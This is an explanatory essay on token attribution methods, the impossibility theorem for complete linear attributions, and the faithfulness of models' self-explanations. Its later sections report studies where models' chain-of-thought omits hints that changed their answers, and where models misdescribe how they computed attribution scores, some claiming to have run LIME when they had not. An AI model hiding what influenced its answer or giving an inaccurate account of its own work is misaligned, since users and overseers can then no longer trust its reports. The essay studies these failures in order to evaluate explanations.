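Bastings and colleagues avoided some of these problems by planting the evidence themselves, in the form of artificial tokens. Before testing any attribution method, they checked that a model trained on data with the planted tokens scored close to 100% on test texts containing them, and that a model trained on the original data did no better than chance on those texts. Together these results show that the first model relies on the planted tokens and that nothing else in the texts would be enough to reach that score.

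Testing with a planted rule doesn't require deleting tokens or asking people which words matter, but it covers only the kinds of rules someone thought to plant. A method that finds one decisive token may still fail when the answer depends on twenty facts, or when the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

### Matching the test to the question

Completeness is easier to check than faithfulness but can't replace it. In Nguyen's experiments on a mixture-of-experts model, IG rankings beat random orders in deletion tests for 91% of output tokens, despite large completeness errors. The size of the error accounted for at most about 7% of the variation in how well the rankings did.

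Nguyen also says that, to fit the question, a test should change only the tokens that were eligible for a score, keep everything else fixed, and measure the same quantity the scores explain. If a map attributes an answer to the prompt alone, the test must leave the generated prefix unchanged. If the map explains the log-probability of a response, the test must rescore that response rather than score a new one.

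### Two functions with the same score

Even perfectly computed scores can be uninformative about a change the user cares about. Take two models with one input:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2.$$

With a baseline of 0 and a real input of 1, both outputs rise from 0 to 1. Each model has only one input, so any method that satisfies completeness gives that input a score of 1 in both models. But raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $g$ to 0.88. The slope at $x = 1$ is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$.

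The score is a total over the whole path from 0 to 1, so it doesn't show that the output of $g$ rises above 1 along the way and is already falling at the end. The table lists three conclusions that people might draw from a score, each with a function for which it is false.

| Observation | Tempting conclusion | Counterexample at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| The score is positive | More of this feature would raise the output | $3x - 2x^2$ has a score of 1, but its output falls if $x$ rises |
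| The score is zero | The feature has no effect | $x - x^2$ has a score of 0, but its output falls from 0 to −0.11 at $x = 1.1$ |
| Two models have different scores | They respond differently to a change | A function that equals $x$ near 1 but is −4 at the baseline scores 5, yet behaves like $f$ near 1 |

These mistakes can have consequences in medical research. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a cancer-trial study in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

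Suppose a prompt offers a language model a product for 200 dollars, and the price gets a positive score towards "buy", with a masked price as the baseline. This means the model is more likely to answer "buy" at 200 dollars than when it can't see the price. The score doesn't show whether a price of 220 dollars would make "buy" more or less likely.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that $f$ and $g$ are not an exceptional case. They treat the user as running a statistical test to find out which of two behaviours a model shows when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its real value, for instance whether the output rises or falls. The null hypothesis is that the model belongs to $\mathcal{F}_0$, the set of all models with the first behaviour. The alternative is that it belongs to $\mathcal{F}_1$, the set of all models with the second.

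The user sees only the attribution scores $\Phi(f)$ and follows some rule $h$, which turns them into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

$$\mathrm{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0}\big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it. The symbol "inf" means that each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst.

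The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. IG and SHAP have both properties. There are two further assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously over a range wider than the neighbourhood $\delta$, and the baseline, or part of it if it is a distribution, lies in that range but outside the neighbourhood.
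2. The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that show either behaviour near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks satisfy this.

Under these conditions, for every input, every feature and every rule $h$,

$$\mathrm{Spec} \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}.$$

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a fair coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. No rule based on the scores can guarantee anything better.

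The proof constructs two different models with the same scores. If a model depends only on feature $j$, linearity and completeness fix that feature's score as the output at the real input minus the output at the baseline (or the average output, for a baseline distribution). The behaviour we are testing determines the output near the input but not at the baseline, so we can change the function between them to give the score any value.

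In the one-input example, let $\delta = 0.1$. A model's output can rise in a straight line from 0 at the baseline to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then fall with a slope of −1. Its output at $x = 1$ is 1, so its score is 1, the same as for $f(x) = x$, which is still rising there. If the line started at −4 instead, the score would be 5, with no change to the model near the input.

If a model in $\mathcal{F}_0$ and a model in $\mathcal{F}_1$ have the same scores, the rule rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $p$ for both. Its specificity is then at most $1 - p$ and its sensitivity at most $p$, so their sum is at most 1.

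Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that any summary of a model will be the same for some pair of different models. They add that such a pair exists for any local difference the user wants to detect. Making the neighbourhood smaller doesn't help, because the baseline stays outside it. The plain gradient passes the test for small enough changes, because it measures the slope at the input itself.

### What happened with trained networks

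A worst case may never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They used the functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, which are too simple for the theorem to cover. At $x = 1$, for a certain range of baselines, the sign of the score differed from the sign of the slope in 25 to 50% of cases.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 examples per network, they raised and lowered individual features by up to 10% of their range and recorded how the output changed. They used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

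SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. IG usually did worse with an all-zero baseline than with one that set each feature to its minimum, though both were often close to guessing. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

The image result is less surprising because each feature was a single pixel, and few classifiers depend on one pixel. The failure of SHAP and IG matters more on the tabular data, which is closer to what people use attribution for. None of the networks was a language model.

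These results don't contradict the 91% that Nguyen reports. A deletion test moves features towards a baseline, which is close to what IG measures. Bilodeau and colleagues ask about small changes in either direction, and a method that does well on deletion tests can still do badly on those.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what change is of interest, making it, and running the model. They also work out how many runs this takes. Suppose the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, and we want to detect an effect larger than $\varepsilon$ when the feature moves by up to $\delta$. We try $n$ random values and report an effect if any of them produces one that large. This never reports an effect where there is none, and its sensitivity is

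$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. When ten features can change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, reaching 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

For text, the number of model runs depends on how specific the question is. To find out how much "spring" mattered as opposed to "autumn", we score the same response twice, once with each word in the prompt. If we don't know which replacement to try, we have to try every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that takes 100,000 runs for one position and 100 million for all positions in a 1,000-token prompt. Shilpika and colleagues average over the whole vocabulary in this way, and applied their attribution method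 to seven short prompts and models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. Having the model write new responses requires even more computation. With 100 responses to each version of a prompt, testing a single swap takes 200 complete responses.

Scores can reduce this work by suggesting which swap to try. Shilpika and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a short text labelled "Passage" about the Cassini space probe and asked when it was launched. The model gave the right year in a muddled reply. The second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the token the model preferred in that position was "entence". This suggested changing the label to "Sentence", and when they ran the model again with that label, the reply was more coherent. Changing the label to "Passentence" also worked.

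### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every model in a rich class. But training doesn't pick models from that class at random, so scores may still be informative about the models it produces. Anyone who relies on this has to show it for their own kind of model and question, and the experiments on small networks suggest that it can't be assumed.

The published proof covers continuous inputs, while users of a language model swap whole words. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would carry over to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A one-word example shows why. If "spring" is the real word and a mask is the baseline, completeness fixes the score from the outputs for those two. The output for "autumn" could be anything without changing the score.

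Nguyen notes that IG isn't complete in practice on a mixture-of-experts model, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply there. This doesn't make the scores more trustworthy, because the numerical error that breaks completeness adds no information about "autumn". The theorem also doesn't cover gradient norms or attention weights, so whether they work remains an open question.

The more useful solution is to break the first assumption deliberately by using a contrasting word, such as "autumn", as the baseline. The score can then be used to answer the question, but only because it is now the result of a direct query.

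## Does token attribution reveal a model's reasons?

Suppose a bank's model reads a loan application with a note from the branch manager that says, "I'd be inclined to decline this one." The model rejects the application and explains that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. With the note, the probability of rejection is 0.80. If the bank deletes the note and lets the model reason and answer again, the probability falls to 0.40. When the applicant asks for the reason for the rejection, she could mean four different things.

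### Four things people call a reason

| Sense of "reason" | In the loan case | What a token score can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The input that made a difference | The manager's note | A measure of the note's influence |
| The rule that connected the input to the answer | "Do as the manager says", or "The manager may know something that isn't in the file" | A clue to which words the rule uses |
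| The goal or disposition that made the rule apply | A habit of agreeing with staff, acquired in training | Almost nothing, unless the prompt states the goal |
| The justification the model states | "Her debts are too high for her income" | A check on whether the debt figures had any influence |

Both rules in the table fit the note's score, because the score describes only one of the many applications a rule covers. To tell the rules apart, the bank could run a second experiment with "I haven't read the file" added to the note. A model that simply defers to the manager would still reject with a probability of about 0.80, while one that treats the note as evidence should go back to about 0.40.

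In one of the planted-token tests by Bastings and colleagues, the order of two artificial tokens determines the label. A perfect attribution map would highlight the same two tokens whichever came first, so a developer would have to compare several texts to discover that order matters. Bastings and colleagues doubt that people could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights.

Goals are even harder to identify with token attribution. An instruction in the bank's prompt, such as "Give weight to the views of branch staff", can receive a score, but if the model picked up that habit in training, no token expresses it. Researchers had to trace features inside the network to find the trained bias in the model that recommended chocolate for soup.

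The bank can use an attribution score to test part of the stated justification. If the debt figures have almost no influence on "reject", the bank has reason to doubt the explanation, unless the same information appears elsewhere in the file.

### What attribution is good at finding

The best evidence for attribution comes from shortcuts, such as the planted tokens that the gradient norm reliably found in BERT classifiers. Real shortcuts can be similar. Bastings and colleagues cite film-review classifiers that largely ignore the review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", and medical image classifiers that relied on marks doctors had left, a problem that heat maps helped expose. A developer who sees such a mark highlighted can tell that something is wrong without knowing the model's goals.

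Attribution is also useful for locating the source of a statement, because the reader can check the result. If the model's letter says that the applicant owes 31,000 dollars, a clerk can run attribution on that figure over the file and open the highlighted page. If the highlight is wrong, the clerk loses a minute. Monteiro Paes and colleagues designed their method, MExGen, for tasks like this, in which a model summarises a supplied text or answers questions about it.

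Attribution can also draw attention to a cue that nobody thought to ask about, such as the applicant's first name. The score doesn't show that the influence was improper. The name could lower the chance of approval because of prejudice in the training data, or because it matches the name of a debtor elsewhere in the file.

### Models often leave out what changed their answer

A model can state rules and goals in words, so its own account might seem a better source for them than token attribution. Researchers commonly test such accounts by adding a hint to the prompt. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Comparing the answers with and without the hint shows whether it had influence, so the test doesn't need attribution scores.

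In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, such as suggesting an answer or arranging the worked examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes that work and a 2025 study in which Chen, Benton and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation can still omit something that influenced the answer.

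Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The models acknowledged influential hints in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. For hints that appeal to someone's opinion, like the manager's note, the average was 53.9%. These figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. In a separate study, Young had three automatic classifiers judge the same 10,276 cases, and the overall acknowledgment rates they produced differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On opinion hints, some of the classifiers agreed with each other hardly more often than chance.

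The result also depends on whether the reader sees the model's thinking text or only its visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the thinking text but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. The answer alone would therefore have shown no sign of the hint in about two thirds of the cases. Even the thinking text may not be conclusive, because a keyword search can't distinguish "The manager is right" from "I'll ignore the manager".

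### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a model's written reasoning unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that changed the answer. A short text can't describe everything that happened in the network, so it may accurately reflect part of the process and still leave out the hint. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, three question sets and three kinds of hint. In every combination, when the model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of cases.

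They then tested whether the reasoning in those cases had mattered. In one test, they replaced it with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama-3.2-3B when black squares marked the suggested answer. In a second test, they made the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time and checked the answer it gave without reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the testable cases contained a step that mattered, whatever the question set or hint.

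Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B with 16 responses but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. For hints given as metadata or black squares, extra responses made little difference.

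They take the rise as a sign that single responses are incomplete. But the chance of at least one mention can never fall as the number of responses grows. If a model mentions the hint in 13% of its responses, independently each time, the chance for 16 responses is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89.$$

The applicant gets only one letter, and a model like this would have an 87% chance of leaving out the manager's note. The difference between hints is more informative. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging, but not metadata or a black square.

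Their most useful analysis separates the hint's direct effect from its effect through the reasoning. Let $x$ be the prompt without the hint and $x_h$ the prompt with it, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning the model writes in each case. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\big], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\big].$$

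In the loan case, the probabilities of rejection might be as follows.

| | Reasoning written without the note | Reasoning written with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Note absent | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Note present | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The note's direct effect is 0.10, and its indirect effect through the reasoning is 0.30, for a total of 0.40. A token score that keeps the reasoning fixed would measure only the difference between 0.80 and 0.70, which is a quarter of the total effect.

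With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed clearly from zero for all three small models on every question set, although the reasoning didn't mention the hint. So the reasoning influenced the decision, but it can still be a poor account of it. In the loan case, the note leads the model to write about debts, and that text makes rejection more likely, but it doesn't tell the applicant that the manager objected.

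The results depend partly on an automatic judge that was poor at detecting mentions of the hint, with 36% precision and 31% recall. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests using only reasoning that contained no words from the hint, their conclusions didn't change. In two larger models they tested, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B, the share of reasoning that omitted the hint was still high but fell to 65% in the best case.

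### Scores, self-explanations and edits rarely agree

Attribution can help compare a verdict with its justification. CC-SHAP, a measure that Zaman and Srivastava cite, compares the input tokens' scores for the answer with their scores for the reasoning. If the note scores high for "reject" but low for the justifying sentence about debts, the verdict and its justification depend on different parts of the file.

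Other researchers ask the model itself to score words or edit the input. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that the most faithful type of self-explanation depended on the model and the task. In sentiment classification, Llama 2's explanations were most faithful when it edited the text to change its own classification, Mistral's when it listed the important words, and Falcon 40B's when it blanked them out.

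Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops. The team asked Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B for a verdict, a score for each part of the records, and an edit that would reverse the verdict. They also computed scores and edits with external methods, which change the records and run the model again.

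If a model's scores and edits reflect the same decision, the words it edits should be among those it scored highest. On average, only 0% to 5% of the edited words were, depending on the model and prompt. For whole fields, such as a product name or a price, the range was 1% to 45%. A low overlap doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong, because changing a word that had little influence can still reverse a verdict if the new word contradicts the other record. But the scores were also unstable when Teofili and colleagues changed the style of the prompt. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5.

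| Test | Self-explanations | External methods |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion test of word scores (lower is better) | 0.13 to 0.31 | Below 0.1 |
| Edits to whole fields that reversed the verdict | 63% to 81% | 82% to 100% |

External methods did better on both tests, but the tests favour methods that work by changing the input. One external method, CERTA, keeps changing a record until the model's verdict changes, so its 100% success rate is largely a result of its design.

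Teofili and colleagues then asked the models how they had calculated their scores. ChatGPT-5's answers usually said that it had run LIME and gave the formulas, but several said that the values were placeholders or came from a simple rule. Claude's answers described a rule of thumb and said that it had not run the full LIME algorithm. Llama's answers varied from one record to the next. None of the models had run a formal attribution method. Their self-explanations were still useful as a first guess, because external methods that tested only the parts the models had named gave nearly as good results with 10 to 100 times fewer tokens.

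In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues asked ten models to explain their verdict on a text by making a small edit that would reverse it. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. When the prompt told the models to identify the key evidence first, their edits overlapped more with the passages people had marked as important but reversed the verdict less often.

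Even a successful edit may not identify the original cause. Tripling the applicant's income might turn "reject" into "approve" whatever the manager thinks.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models to explain their own answers in one word, using explanations built from the word that an attribution method scores highest. Such a model learns to name an influential input, but not the rule or goal behind its answer, and it may also learn the attribution method's mistakes.

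### Do explanations help to predict the next answer?

If an explanation captures the rule a model used, it should help someone predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* with 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one passage. GPT-5-mini was given a small model's answer to the first question and predicted that model's answer to the second, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The attribution scores came from MExGen. The table shows how much each explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions for the three models tested.

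| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Highest-scored word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Highest-scored sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Attribution result rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Model's justification, written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning, written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Single words didn't help, but the highest-scored sentence helped more than the model's own justification. But the benefit of attribution may depend on the test. Hong and Roth also trained small student models to imitate the original ones, and the gains didn't carry over reliably.

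Written reasoning did best, but most of its benefit wasn't specific to the model that wrote it. Llama-3-8B's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2 on average. About three quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage or the task. In one example, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention the Office of Eastern Medicine, and the next question asks when that office was founded.

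### How people read highlights

Hong and Roth leave open how closely GPT-5-mini's predictions match people's understanding. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), 136 people judged whether an AI system had answered questions about a text correctly. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong. Some saw the 15 words with the highest scores from integrated gradients or relevance propagation. Others saw words highlighted by people, a written explanation or no explanation.

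The type of explanation used for the highlights made no significant difference to how accurately people judged the answers, though groups of about 15 people are too small to rule out a modest effect. People who trusted the AI more, or were more satisfied with the explanations, did worse. The group with highlights from integrated gradients reported the least trust and was the most accurate. Distrust helped in this test because half of the answers were wrong, so the pattern may not hold for a model that is usually right.

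Pafla and colleagues warn of explanation confirmation bias, in which people judge a highlight by whether it matches their own idea of what is relevant. A clerk who expects debts to matter would find highlighted debt figures reassuring and might dismiss a highlighted note from the manager as noise.

In *HoT* (2025), a model marks the facts that support its answer, and people checked answers nearly 25% faster with these marks. With the marks, they recognized 84% of the correct answers as correct but only 55% of the wrong answers as wrong, which is little better than guessing. Because the model writes the marks itself, these results may not apply to attribution scores.

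People can also misread how strongly a word is highlighted. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) studied how people interpret explanations because most research had focused on producing them. In the experiment in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), people's ratings of a word's importance depended on how the words next to it were highlighted. The paper also cites evidence that word length distorts these judgments.

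None of these human studies had people use token scores to predict a language model's next answer or to correct the model, so they can't show whether the scores help people understand a model's reasons.

### A partial explanation, or an invitation to guess?

Supporters of attribution can accept most of these limits. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a newsletter article, points out that a language model is a classifier that chooses among tokens, so methods such as Shapley values can explain its outputs too. It adds that research into these models' inner workings has not helped their users much. On this view, a score is a partial explanation, like most explanations people give each other. "Because the manager objected" is a fair answer to "Why was I rejected?", even though it omits how the model weighs managers' opinions and where it learned to do so.

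Pafla and colleagues cite Rudin's argument that highlighting the relevant parts of an input doesn't show how the model used them. Critics worry about how readers supply the missing explanation. If an attribution map highlights an applicant's postcode, for example, it is compatible both with a regulator's inference of discrimination and with the bank's reply that the model considered local house prices.

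Much of this risk comes from presenting a score as a coloured map. The map doesn't show what the input was compared with, and readers tend to mistake the colours for reasons. The bank could instead write, "Without the manager's note, the chance of rejection falls from 80% to 40%." This describes one influence on the decision without explaining why the note mattered. The applicant can also challenge it by asking what would have happened with a different note.

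To find out whether the decision was fair, the bank would still need to know the rule behind it. The impossibility theorem rules out any general guarantee that complete and linear scores predict how changing the note, the postcode or the debts would affect the decision, so the bank would have to test those changes across many applications.
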